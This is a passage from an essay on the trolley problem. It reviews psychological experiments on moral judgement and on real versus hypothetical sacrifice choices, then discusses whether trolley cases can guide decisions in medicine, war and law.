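The experiments support the first premise only in part. In the Western countries Bago and colleagues studied, the average rating was 1.46 points lower for dropping the man through a trapdoor than for turning the trolley, and another 0.59 points lower for pushing him with a pole. Personal force therefore accounts for less than a third of the total difference in those countries, and a little under half in the Eastern and Southern countries. The rest has to do with what the trapdoor and the push have in common. In both cases, the agent puts a man in the trolley's path and uses his body to stop it. Defenders of double effect, of Thomson's distributive exemption and of Kant's ban on using people all think this matters.

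Greene suspects that the distinction between means and side effects, which followers of double effect rely on, also comes from a limitation of the mind. When we consider a plan, we attend to the steps that lead to the goal and may hardly notice harmful side effects. If so, people approve of turning the trolley partly because they overlook the man on the side track. But this explanation could equally favour Thomson's later view, because if we attended to that man properly, we might decide that it is wrong to kill him too.

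The philosopher Selim Berker made the best-known reply in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He objects that no experiment can establish the second premise. Greene and Singer have to rely on a moral intuition that personal force is irrelevant, which they reach by reflection, as philosophers have always done. In Berker's view, the brain scans then contribute nothing to the argument.

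Berker is right about where the premise comes from, but Greene can accept this because he does not claim to derive moral conclusions from psychology alone. Few deontologists think it matters in itself whether an agent uses muscular force, but without experiments deontologists would not know how far their own verdicts depended on it. This gives psychology a modest role, based on studies of judgement rather than brain scans.

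Berker also pointed out that the early theory did not match the deontological verdicts it was meant to explain. In a version of Kamm's turntable case, swinging the five out of the trolley's path crushes a bystander. This counts as a personal harm under Greene's 2001 definition, because the agent does not deflect an existing threat, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Personal force explains people's responses better, but Greene admits that this account is incomplete. For example, people dislike firing even a fake gun at someone, though pulling a trigger is more like flipping a switch than pushing someone.

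Even if we grant the first three premises, the conclusion at step 4 removes only one reason to think that pushing is wrong, and does not show that pushing is permissible. A Kantian can still object on the principle that we may not use people without their consent, which rules out the trapdoor as well as the push. The trapdoor was acceptable to 59% to 63% of Greene's participants, but this is a problem for that Kantian only if he relies on majority opinion.

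The argument needs the fifth premise to get from doubt about one verdict to a case for the minimising rule, and that premise is the weakest. Berker argued that an intuition can also go wrong by *ignoring* something relevant. Deontologists think we make this mistake when we look only at the number of deaths. To rule that out, Greene and Singer would have to show that only the outcome matters, which is the point in dispute.

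The evolutionary argument has the same difficulty. Natural selection presumably shaped both our concern for other people's lives and our aversion to pushing them, so if an evolutionary origin discredits one, it seems to discredit the other. Singer replied that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one may be a rational insight rather than an inherited feeling. Perhaps it is, but most deontologists already agree that five deaths are worse. They deny that this entitles us to kill someone, and Singer would need a further insight to show that it does.

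Order effects give another reason to doubt that the intuitions behind the minimising rule are more reliable. In Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's experiment, the verdict that changed when people read about the footbridge first was their approval of turning the trolley. The order of the cases is as irrelevant as whether Joe uses his muscles. By the third premise, we should therefore put less trust in our verdict on Bystander, which is one of the few that deontologists and utilitarians share.

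Professional training does not seem to reduce order effects. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, and found effects of similar size in all three groups. The order of the cases even affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect. In a later study, order still influenced philosophers when the researchers asked them to reflect carefully before answering.

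Many people give the same answer whichever case they see first, so an order effect does not make every answer worthless. But it counts against any theory that relies on small differences between verdicts, such as the 16 points between Mikhail's two Loop cases. Greene and Singer could stop using verdicts about cases altogether and defend the minimising rule on theoretical grounds. Their opponents could defend the harm-avoidance rule in the same way, and the unreliability of the footbridge verdict would then give neither side an advantage.

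## Do answers to invented dilemmas predict what people do?

Nearly all the verdicts psychologists have collected come from people judging invented stories, where no real person could be hurt. Researchers often treat whether people in general would behave differently if the harm were real and whether a person's answer predicts what that person would do as the same question, but the two can have different answers. Suppose 70 out of 100 people say they would throw a switch. If those 70 and another 20 throw a real one, the survey underestimated the total, but a person's answer still helped predict what they did. If exactly 70 throw it, but those who said they would are no more likely to do so than those who said they wouldn't, the survey got the total right even though people's answers didn't help predict which of them would act.

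### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tried to answer both questions with Belgian students. The researchers used mice as the victims because human victims would have had to consent, whereas the one person in a trolley case has not agreed to anything.

208 students rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in each of ten written dilemmas. They also filled in questionnaires about empathy, psychopathic traits and how much they enjoyed hard thinking. One to two weeks later, they came to the laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never shocked any mice, but the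 students learned this only afterwards. Fifteen students did not turn up and one withdrew on seeing the set-up, which left 192. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the cages and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students who stood in front of real mice, 84% pressed the button to shock one mouse instead of five, while 66% of those who only imagined the choice said they would. As a group, the students were more willing to shock the one mouse than the imagined version suggested.

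The ten written dilemmas predicted what students in the imaginary group said they would do, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no connection). For the real choice, the odds ratio was only 1.35, which could easily have been due to chance. None of the questionnaires predicted the real choice either, although students with more psychopathic traits had approved of more sacrifices on paper. But when facing the real choice, students who had approved of sacrifices on paper were less uncomfortable and had fewer doubts about their decision, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner.

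Some students may not have believed the story. Afterwards, the students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would follow. But only 12 said they had been certain, and the results were much the same when Bostyn and colleagues left those 12 out.

### Did the written answers really fail to predict the choice?

The experiment drew four published replies. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another do not show that the two links differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant, but the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

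In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that they should have made this comparison, but said they had too few participants for it to be conclusive. They still thought they had good evidence that the written dilemmas were of little use for predicting the real choice. That seems too confident, because their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the laboratory. The true link could have been as strong as the one in the imaginary group, or there could have been none.

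In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the researchers had used the ratings. For each dilemma, students had separately rated how acceptable it was to sacrifice the one and to refuse. Since the real choice was between those two options, Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The difference predicted the choice a little better (odds ratio 1.56), but the effect was still not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction loses information, because someone who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as someone who finds neither acceptable.

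Bostyn and others published a replication of the mouse experiment in 2025. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the results of this research with mice as mixed.

*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) raised a different objection, that the ten dilemmas measured what students thought was appropriate, while the laboratory session measured what they did. People can lack the nerve to do what they think is right, or do something they think is wrong. To measure the gap between judgement and action, the experimenters would have had to ask students whether it was right to press the button in that session.

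Gold, Pulford and Colman had made that comparison in 2015, using meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants watched an animation in which five children were about to lose a meal, and could make one other child lose a meal instead. In the switch version they clicked on a switch, and in the footbridge version they dragged a photo of the one child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged the act permissible in the switch version, as in the ordinary trolley cases, but there was no significant difference in how many people did it. This does not prove that the rates were equal, as Colman and colleagues acknowledge, but the difference between Bystander and Footbridge may be larger in what people say than in what they do.

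### Do people sacrifice the one more readily in real life?

The mouse experiment suggests that answers to invented dilemmas do predict what people do. But Gold, Colman and Pulford found the opposite in 2014, when they compared real and hypothetical choices about the orphanage meals.

| What the one stood to lose | Participants | Said they would redirect the harm | Redirected it |
|---|---|---|---|
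| A painful shock (one mouse) | Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| A meal (one child) | British | 91% | 80% |
| A meal (one child) | Chinese | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets pointed out that their experiment involved inflicting pain on animals in the same room, while the other involved withholding a benefit from children on another continent, weeks later. The orphanage also gained meals whatever the participants chose. Any of these differences might explain why the results went in opposite directions, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

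Colman and colleagues suggest that calm people are bad at imagining how they will feel when tense. They cite an experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people could give up money to spare someone else electric shocks. People kept more of the money when the choice was real than when it was imaginary. *What we say and what we do* (2012) reports that the participants met the person at risk and saw the room where the shocks would take place, and that the researchers excluded anyone who expressed disbelief. This is good evidence that people misjudge their own behaviour. But the participants were tempted by money, whereas the trolley cases are deliberately set up so that the bystander has nothing to gain.

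Virtual reality can also make the cases more lifelike. In 2012 Carlos David Navarrete and colleagues put 147 people in a simulated version of Bystander, and 133 (about 90%) diverted the runaway vehicle. Kathryn Francis, Indrajeet Patil and their colleagues separately found that people were more willing to sacrifice the one person in virtual reality than in written versions of the same dilemmas. Most later studies have had similar results.

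These results are hard to explain with Greene's two-process theory. If emotion makes people refuse to sacrifice anyone, a more vivid and upsetting situation should produce more refusals. However, everyone who puts on a headset knows that nobody will die, so virtual reality can test how people respond to seeing and hearing the victims, but not how they act when they believe they are about to kill someone.

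### Shocking human volunteers

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Marie-Céline Gouwy and colleagues replaced the mice with people who really received shocks. Across two experiments, 794 participants faced three volunteers who were working with the researchers. Two would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to have the third shocked instead. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that participants who chose this had to walk up to the third volunteer, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder.

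The participants had answered a set of written dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time their answers predicted how they acted. The research paper describes the link as moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in his account for general readers. Both descriptions are compatible with the result of the mouse experiment, a weak link in the same direction that could have been due to chance.

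The researchers also varied the volunteers' gender and the distance between participants and volunteers. Neither made a significant difference to what people chose. The result for distance matches what Greene and colleagues found with their trapdoor.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same decision again. About a third of them switched, mostly to share the pain out more equally. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision "told us nothing" about the second. This is compatible with two-thirds of people choosing the same option twice. If 79% of people redirect the shock each time, and their two choices are unrelated, then 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%, will choose the same option both times by chance.

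These people may still have had settled principles. By the second round, some volunteers had already been hurt and others had been spared, so someone who cares about fairness had a good reason to reverse the decision, although the number of people at risk was the same. One participant said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before".

Participants gave many different reasons for their choices. Some followed the minimising rule and said it was better for one person to suffer than two. Others followed the harm-avoidance rule and refused to hurt anyone. Some left the shock where it was because the two volunteers at least had each other, while the third would suffer alone. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim, and one of them said fate had decided who sat where.

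A researcher who recorded only whether people pressed the button would have classed everyone who let the two people be shocked as a deontologist. But the participant who thought pain is easier to bear in company was trying to reduce suffering, and didn't measure it by the number of people shocked.

The experiment also differs from the trolley cases in that the third person was a volunteer who had agreed to the possibility of a shock, a problem that had led Bostyn and colleagues to use mice in 2018. Because of that agreement, the harm-avoidance rule arguably did not forbid pressing the button. Participants who refused may have had a stricter rule in mind, or may have felt that agreeing to take part in an experiment is different from agreeing to be the one who suffers.

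### Money, and other choices between ends and means

For an experiment with money at stake, Dickinson invited back people who had answered written trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and 301 took part. This time the tracks held bags of money instead of people, and each bag was worth a one-dollar bonus to another participant. In 15 scenarios with different numbers of bags, participants chose whether to divert a trolley that would destroy every bag it hit. Dickinson then picked scenarios and decision-makers at random and paid bonuses based on their choices.

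He classed people as utilitarian if they always destroyed the smaller number of bags. Those whose old answers had been utilitarian in the same sense were 13 percentage points more likely to be classed this way, after he adjusted for factors such as age and sex. Any link after so long is impressive. But in half of the scenarios that counted, one of the tracks was empty, so nobody had to lose anything. In the scenarios with bags on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was not significant by the usual two-sided test.

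Some of the link may therefore reflect how carefully people answer, since neither rule gives a reason to let a trolley destroy five bags when it could run down an empty track. In line with this, people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they check a tempting first answer, were more likely to choose the smaller loss throughout.

In *Ends versus Means* (2024), Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Luca Henkel tested whether people who put outcomes first in a trolley dilemma also do so elsewhere. Participants faced a trolley dilemma with real stakes, four new games in which a good result required objectionable means, and a rule-following task. Depending on the task, between 20% and 44% did not choose the best outcome. But they were not the same people each time, and choices in the trolley dilemma did not predict any other choice between ends and means.

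The same participants were fairly consistent in how generous they were when their own money was at stake. So the experiment could detect stable differences between people, which makes the lack of a pattern in the other tasks more informative. That lack suggests that whether most people give more weight to avoiding harm or to minimising suffering depends on the situation, and that they are not utilitarians or deontologists in any general sense.

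### Are the stories too unrealistic?

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, worried that trolley dilemmas lack three kinds of realism. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* explains that a study has little *experimental realism* if participants don't find it engaging or take it seriously, and little *mundane realism* if the situation is unlike anything in everyday life. It has *psychological realism* if it sets off the same mental processes as real moral choices do. Psychological realism matters most, since how lifelike a story is doesn't determine whether it sets off those processes.

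Plunkett and Greene think the critics misunderstand the dilemmas' purpose. Psychologists use visual illusions to study how sight works, without expecting them to measure how good a person's eyesight is. Similarly, the contrast between Bystander and Footbridge can reveal competing processes within each person, even if it reveals little about how people differ. This is a fair defence of the experiments on personal force, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the answers predict behaviour.

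In *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) offer another defence of invented dilemmas. Few of us will ever have to decide whom to sacrifice, but we constantly judge people who make hard decisions, and we use those judgements to choose friends and politicians. Written dilemmas are a good way to study these judgements because we usually learn about other people's decisions from descriptions too.

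Researchers had found in earlier trolley studies that people's verdicts depended on the agent's role in the story. In 2014 Gold, Pulford and Colman tested whether realism makes a difference by looking for this effect in a more familiar setting. In written versions, the effect reversed. When they staged the situation in a laboratory, with quiz players who could lose their winnings, the original effect returned in people's views of what the agent ought to do, but role had no effect on whether they thought the act was right. So changing the setting can alter the pattern of people's verdicts as well as how many approve.

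Kneer and Hannikainen (2021), in *Trolleys, triage and Covid-19*, found that people were more inclined to save the greater number in dilemmas about rationing intensive care than in non-medical dilemmas with the same structure. They attributed this to the greater realism of the medical cases. Another possible reason is that people expect hospitals to ration treatment but do not expect passers-by to decide who lives.

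Anita Körner and Roland Deutsch based their dilemmas on historical events. Participants found these more realistic, less absurd and more engaging than the standard ones. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* uses one of their cases, about a veterinarian who infects animals with deadly diseases every day for research that could save many more animals in the long run.

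Standard dilemmas cannot distinguish an objection to killing from a preference for doing nothing, which led Gawronski and colleagues to devise the CNI model. The veterinarian's case also avoids this flaw, because he is already causing harm and would have to give up his work to obey a rule against it.

The same flaw affects the mouse experiment. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) argues that Bostyn and colleagues had no grounds for calling the students who pressed the button "consequentialist" and the rest "deontological", because they had shown only that more people act when the mice are real. Perhaps everyone weighs the options the same way, and a ticking clock and a button make people readier to act. Researchers could test this with a version in which the shock goes to the one mouse unless the student presses the button, which sends it to the five. If real mice made students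 readier to press in that version too, the 18-point difference would have little to do with minimising harm.

### From shocks to deaths

No ethics committee would approve an experiment in which participants could kill someone, so all the evidence from real choices concerns harms like a brief shock, a missed meal or a lost dollar. Gold, Pulford and Colman found in 2013 that people's judgements about hypothetical cases follow the same pattern whether the victims stand to lose money or their lives. This gives some reason to think that findings about small harms also apply to large ones. But the comparison was only between hypothetical cases, so it did not test whether people's actions would follow the same pattern.

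There are reasons to doubt that choices in the shock experiment would predict what people do when lives are at stake. Participants could even out the harm by choosing a different victim in the second round, but nobody can compensate a man killed by a trolley. Participants also go home after a debriefing, whereas a bystander who turns a real trolley may face a trial, the dead man's family and years of remorse.

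Whether it is right to harm one to spare others may also depend on how severe the harm is. Many people who would blacken a stranger's toenail to save five lives would not kill him to save them, and someone can, without contradiction, redirect a shock from five mice to one while believing that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. We can therefore infer very little from the 84% who pressed the button about how many people would throw the switch in Bystander, and even less about how many would push a man off a bridge.

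Small harms are better evidence of how well people predict their own behaviour. If students misjudge what they would do about a shock to a mouse, it would be rash to trust their predictions about killing, a choice hardly any of them have ever really faced. But people may have much firmer convictions about killing than about mild shocks, which could make their answers a better guide to what they would do.

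## Can verdicts about trolley cases guide decisions in war, medicine and law?

People do use trolley cases to think about real decisions. According to the New Statesman (2025), instructors at West Point, the US military academy, have taught the trolley problem to future officers for many years. Kamm thinks the problem covers any choice with the same structure, such as whether to redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town. An argument from the invented case to the real decision goes roughly like this:

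1. The bystander may turn the trolley.
2. Redirecting the flood is like turning the trolley in every way that matters morally.
3. If two acts are alike in every way that matters morally, either both are permissible or both are wrong.
4. So we may redirect the flood.

Thomson came to reject line 1, and line 3 is close to a truism. In practice, line 2 is usually the hardest to defend, because doing so requires knowing which features matter morally, and philosophers disagree about that. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the answer. The flood is an existing threat, and saving the city doesn't depend on anyone being in the country town, so the case is equivalent to the trolley case under double effect, Thomson's 1985 theory and Kamm's principle. But real decisions also have features that are deliberately left out of trolley cases.

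### What the stories leave out

The most obvious difference between trolley cases and real decisions is uncertainty. Suppose that each of the five has only a 10% chance of being killed, because they will probably hear the trolley and jump clear, while the man on the side track is in a narrow tunnel and has a 90% chance. Leaving the switch alone then results in 0.5 deaths on average, and throwing it results in 0.9. Under the minimising rule, the bystander should now do nothing, although the numbers of people on the tracks are unchanged. Kahn quotes a similar complaint from Allen Wood, that a real bystander would not know whether a dozen more people were standing out of sight further down the side track.

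Uncertainty may also affect the verdicts. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) points out that attacking someone and harming her as a side effect often carry very different probabilities of harm and benefit. If people have learned to condemn attacks partly because attacks reliably hurt someone, they may still condemn them in a story where the probabilities are equal.

Foot admitted that real life rarely offers certainty, but she wrote that medicine contains "certainties so complete that it would be a mere quibble" to speak of probable outcomes. Her examples came from the debate about abortion. Catholics who accepted the doctrine of double effect allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's womb, which kills the foetus as a side effect. They did not allow him to crush a child's skull during labour, even if the mother would otherwise die. Both operations are certain to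 kill, so a difference in probability can't explain why anyone would judge them differently.

The stories also leave out other options. A real bystander could shout, telephone the control room or look for a brake, and his first duty would be to try. Some critics recommend spending less time on hard choices and more on making sure we always have another option. Kamm replies that this would not help us test moral theories, because they give different answers only when the other options have run out. She is right about that, but an official who expects to face a trolley case may stop looking for alternatives too soon.

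The people in the stories also have hardly any roles or histories. Wood notes that a passer-by would surely be breaking the law by touching the switches, whereas a signalman has authority over them and a duty to everyone on the line. A doctor owes her own patients more than she owes strangers. Nobody asks for the consent of the man on the side track, but patients can usually say what they want, and soldiers may have volunteered.

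Finally, hospitals, armies and governments repeatedly make the kind of choice that the bystander makes once. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) describes a vaccine that kills about one in every million people who receive it. If ten million people are vaccinated, we can describe each injection as almost perfectly safe, or the programme as one that will kill about ten people. The chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. Someone who accepts small risks but forbids acts that are sure to kill would approve of every injection but condemn the programme, even though the programme consists only of those injections.

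### A sideshow or a controlled experiment?

Barbara Fried thinks these omissions make the trolley cases nearly useless, and in a passage Kahn quotes, she calls the whole enterprise "a moral sideshow". In *What does matter?* (2012), she says the cases share four features: the agents know the consequences for certain, they are individuals and not institutions, they can identify the victims, who are close by, and they decide only once. Outside crime, almost all the harm people do to one another comes from useful activities, such as driving and building, that put unidentified people at some risk. Fried argues that we cannot use principles designed for trolley cases to decide which of these risks are acceptable.

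Absolute rules are hard to apply to risky acts. If the harm-avoidance rule forbids every act that might kill an innocent person, nobody may drive a car. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it forbids almost nothing, since even a loaded gun can misfire. A rule that forbids any act with more than a 10% chance of killing someone would permit two acts that each carry an independent 6% risk, although their combined risk is about 11.6%. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories which give some reasons infinite weight may become irrelevant to real decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

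Lillehammer describes a proposal by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless to extend the trolley principles to risk. They regard exposing someone to a risk as a kind of harm in itself, and think innocent people have a right not to be exposed, though other considerations can outweigh that right. They also think that exposing people to risk in order to make use of them is harder to justify than exposing them as a side effect. If they are right, a company that tests a dangerous drug on people without their knowledge needs a stronger justification than one whose lorries make a road slightly more dangerous. This answers the objection that the principles don't cover risk, but it doesn't settle how much risk the haulage company may impose.

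Defenders of invented cases say that critics misunderstand their purpose. Kamm compares the cases to scientific experiments, because philosophers construct them so that one theory permits an act and another forbids it. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, compare them to randomised controlled trials. A trial of a cancer drug looks nothing like a consultation, in which a doctor and a patient weigh many things at once, but it would be absurd for the doctor to reject the trial for that reason, because it improves one of the beliefs she brings to the consultation. Transplant similarly corrects the belief that we may always kill one person to save five, even if no surgeon ever faces the choice.

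In *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (2023), Guy Crain complained that the cases all involve high stakes, while most moral decisions do not. Stoner and Swartwood reply with one of Peter Unger's stories. Bob has put his retirement savings into an expensive car, which he has parked beyond the end of a railway siding. He can divert a train onto the siding and lose the car, or let the train kill a child. He keeps the car, and nearly everyone thinks this is monstrous. Few people will ever be in Bob's position, but those who condemn him must accept that morality sometimes requires us to give up a lot of money for a stranger. Accepting this may affect how much they give to charity each month.

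This defence works for cases that refute a general belief, because a single counterexample is enough. Stoner and Swartwood themselves insist that using a case as a model for a real decision is much riskier. In the ticking bomb story, torturing one person is the only way to save many innocent lives. Stoner and Swartwood think the story shows that hardly anyone really believes torture is wrong in every imaginable situation, but they call it "a gross abuse" to conclude that governments should have torture as an option.

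The comparison with medical trials also has limits. Doctors can see whether patients who took a drug lived longer, but we have no comparable way to confirm a verdict about a trolley case. A drug that works in a trial may also fail in older patients or in those who take other medicines. Similarly, if Kagan is right that a moral factor can have different weights in different settings, a distinction that matters in a trolley case may not matter in the same way in a hospital.

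Wood is less hostile to trolley cases than he first appears. Kahn notes that Wood concedes human vulnerability and wickedness will probably always force some people into stark choices between the deepest interests of different groups. Kahn also points out that Kant's own story of the murderer at the door is arguably as cartoonish as any trolley case.

### Painkillers, sedation and scarce beds

Double effect has influenced the law on the care of dying patients. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), doctors and gravely ill patients challenged New York's ban on assisting suicide. New York let patients on life support refuse treatment and die, and the challengers argued that it was unequal to deny lethal drugs to dying patients who had no life support to refuse. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban. It called the distinction between letting a patient die and making him die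 "important, logical, rational, and well established", and based it on causation and intent.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist explained why intent matters with the example of a doctor who gives a dying patient large doses of painkillers. The drugs may hasten the patient's death, but the doctor may intend only to relieve pain. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also wrote, in a separate opinion, that patients in New York could obtain palliative care "even when doing so would hasten their deaths".

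Philosophers use the same example to illustrate double effect, but its factual basis is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a large body of research against the idea that opioids hasten death when doctors give them properly for pain. Palliative care specialists agree that opioids used this way rarely slow breathing dangerously. So a doctor who prescribes a carefully adjusted dose usually has no second effect to justify. Doctors and families who wrongly believe that such doses hasten death may leave a patient in pain for fear of killing him.

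Rehnquist also applied the reasoning to terminal sedation, in which doctors make a patient unconscious because nothing else relieves his suffering, and withhold artificial food and fluids. If the patient was not already about to die, dehydration makes his death certain in the sense Foot had in mind. But double effect is a poor justification for the practice. Timothy Quill, the doctor who gave the case its name, argued with Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock that doctors withhold life-prolonging treatment in order to hasten death, which the doctrine forbids. The usual justification is that the patient, or someone who speaks for him, has refused the treatment.

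McIntyre (2004), in *The Double Life of Double Effect*, criticises the Court for assuming that one principle explains both practices. If a dying patient wants to die sooner, and an earlier death would be good for him, it is not clear that his death is a harm that the doctrine could classify as a means or a side effect. Palliative care also differs from the trolley cases because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit, and can agree to both. His doctor can therefore learn very little from a verdict about killing one stranger to save five others.

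Triage is closer to the trolley cases, because the patients compete for the same resources. Foot describes a hospital ward with one dangerously ill patient when ambulances bring in the victims of a multiple crash. She thought we would say, with regret, that we could not spare the whole ward for him. Her theory treats the ward like the scarce drug, because the doctors can treat the crash victims without injuring anyone. The decision is harder when treating someone else means taking a ventilator from a patient who will die without it. Some people would call this withdrawing aid, and others killing. The trolley cases can explain why the difference might matter, but they can't settle which description is correct.

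Lillehammer describes a chapter in which Ezio di Nucci rejects using the trolley problem to show that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it was permissible to lift lockdowns but wrong to pursue herd immunity. A government that lifts a lockdown foresees that people will catch the virus, whereas one that seeks herd immunity through infection *needs* people to catch it. But the two policies might lead to much the same infections among the same people, nearly all of whom could expect both benefits and risks. There would then be no separate group in the position of the man on the side track, who is harmed only for the benefit of others.

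### Bombing and the duty to warn

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has a structure like that of double effect. It forbids attacks that target civilians, but it allows some attacks on military targets that will kill civilians as a side effect. The tactical bomber and the terror bomber illustrate this distinction well. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the story of the tactical bomber leaves out several duties that the International Committee of the Red Cross lists as customary law:

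- **Precaution (Rule 15):** Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to them.
- **Warning (Rule 20):** They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.
- **Removal (Rule 24):** Each side must, as far as feasible, move civilians under its control away from military targets.

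A pilot could meet all four of Mangan's conditions and still break these rules. He might intend only to destroy the munitions factory, and have a serious enough reason to do so, even though a smaller bomb would have spared the houses next door or a warning would have given the residents time to leave. Walzer's requirement that attackers accept some risk to protect civilians partly fills this gap. Rule 24 has no counterpart in the bomber story because it also concerns the side under attack. In Bystander, the comparable question would be why the railway company let a man work on the side track without a lookout.

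Comparing the number of lives at stake, as trolley cases do, doesn't settle decisions in war either. Under the law, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage of the attack. An officer who has learned that five lives outweigh one still doesn't know how many civilian lives destroying a fuel depot is worth. He may also approve hundreds of attacks, so a level of risk that seems tolerable for a single raid could lead to many deaths over a campaign. Trolley cases can teach him to ask whether his plan depends on civilians dying, but the duties to warn people and look for a safer method have to come from other sources.

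### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man seized a motor glider, circled over the banking district of Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed and let the police arrest him. Two years later, with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to avert the danger.

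The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared this provision void. One reason, unrelated to the trolley problem, was that the federal parliament had no power to pass such a law, because the constitution limits what the armed forces may do inside the country (*Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, the Court's 2006 press release).

The other reason was that the provision violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. The hijackers have already made the passengers and crew helpless. The Court held that a state which shot them down to protect others would also be treating them as mere objects. It rejected several attempts to justify the power:

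- Supporters of the law said that people who board a plane implicitly agree to the risk of being shot down. The Court called this an unrealistic fiction.
- They said that the passengers were doomed anyway. The Court replied that human life has the same protection however little of it is left.
- They said that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The Court accepted this duty, but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means.

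The Court also doubted that officials would always fully know what was happening on the plane when they had to decide. If only the hijackers were on board, the argument from dignity did not apply, because they were responsible for the danger and could end it by giving up the attack.

The ruling favours the harm-avoidance rule over the minimising rule in a case where the argument for minimising is unusually strong. Suppose there are 100 innocent people on the plane and 1,000 in the building. If the prediction is right, shooting down the plane reduces the number of deaths from 1,100 to 100. Those 100 lose only minutes of life, whereas the man on the side track would have been safe if nobody had turned the trolley. Anyone who approves of turning the trolley because it saves more people seems to have even more reason to approve of shooting down the plane.

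The Court's claim that the state would be *using* the passengers is questionable. Their deaths are a side effect by Foot's test, because the plan would work just as well if they all survived. They are not being used on Kleingeld's account either, since they play no part in stopping the plane. The Court could have relied more heavily on a different objection, that a state owes protection to everyone on both sides and may not pass a law that gives up one group's lives in advance.

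That objection concerns laws, not individual acts. The Court left open how the criminal law should treat a pilot who shot down a plane anyway. A judge could sympathise with such a pilot, or even excuse him, and still deny that parliament may authorise what he did. So even a firm verdict that one person may act in an emergency does not settle whether the state should have a standing power to do the same.

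### Choosing the rule before anyone knows who will die

Someone could defend the German law by pointing out that a citizen doesn't know in advance whether he will be on the hijacked plane or in the building. If more people are in the building than on the plane, he has a better chance of surviving under a rule that lets the air force shoot the plane down. A similar argument applies to trolleys. Suppose six workmen draw lots each morning to decide which five work on the main track and which one works on the side track. On a day when a runaway trolley heads for the main track, each man's chance of dying is 1 in 6 if bystanders always turn it and 5 in 6 if they never do. Before the draw, every man who wants to live has a reason to choose the rule that bystanders should turn the trolley.

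On this argument, the man on the side track was five times as likely to be among those the rule would have saved, so it is harder for him to complain that the rule simply ignored his interests. He had no such justification under Thomson's distributive exemption. Fried quotes Derek Parfit making a similar point, that we have reasons to want people to save as many lives as possible, since we would be more likely to be among those they saved.

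The trouble is that the same sum works for every case with five people on one side and one on the other.

| Case | What the lots decide | Risk of death if agents always act | Risk of death if they never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Who works on the side track | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |
| Footbridge | Who stands on the bridge | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |
| Transplant | Whose organs stay healthy | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |

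If equal odds justify turning the trolley, they seem to justify cutting up the healthy visitor too. When six people have the same chance of being in each position, each person's risk of death is the expected number of deaths divided by six, so the rule that leads to the fewest deaths is always best for each of them. Fried argues more generally that choosing in ignorance of how things will turn out usually brings us back to adding up harms and benefits. The equal-odds argument therefore gives the minimising rule a new justification, but it cannot explain why people want to follow that rule in Bystander and not in Transplant.

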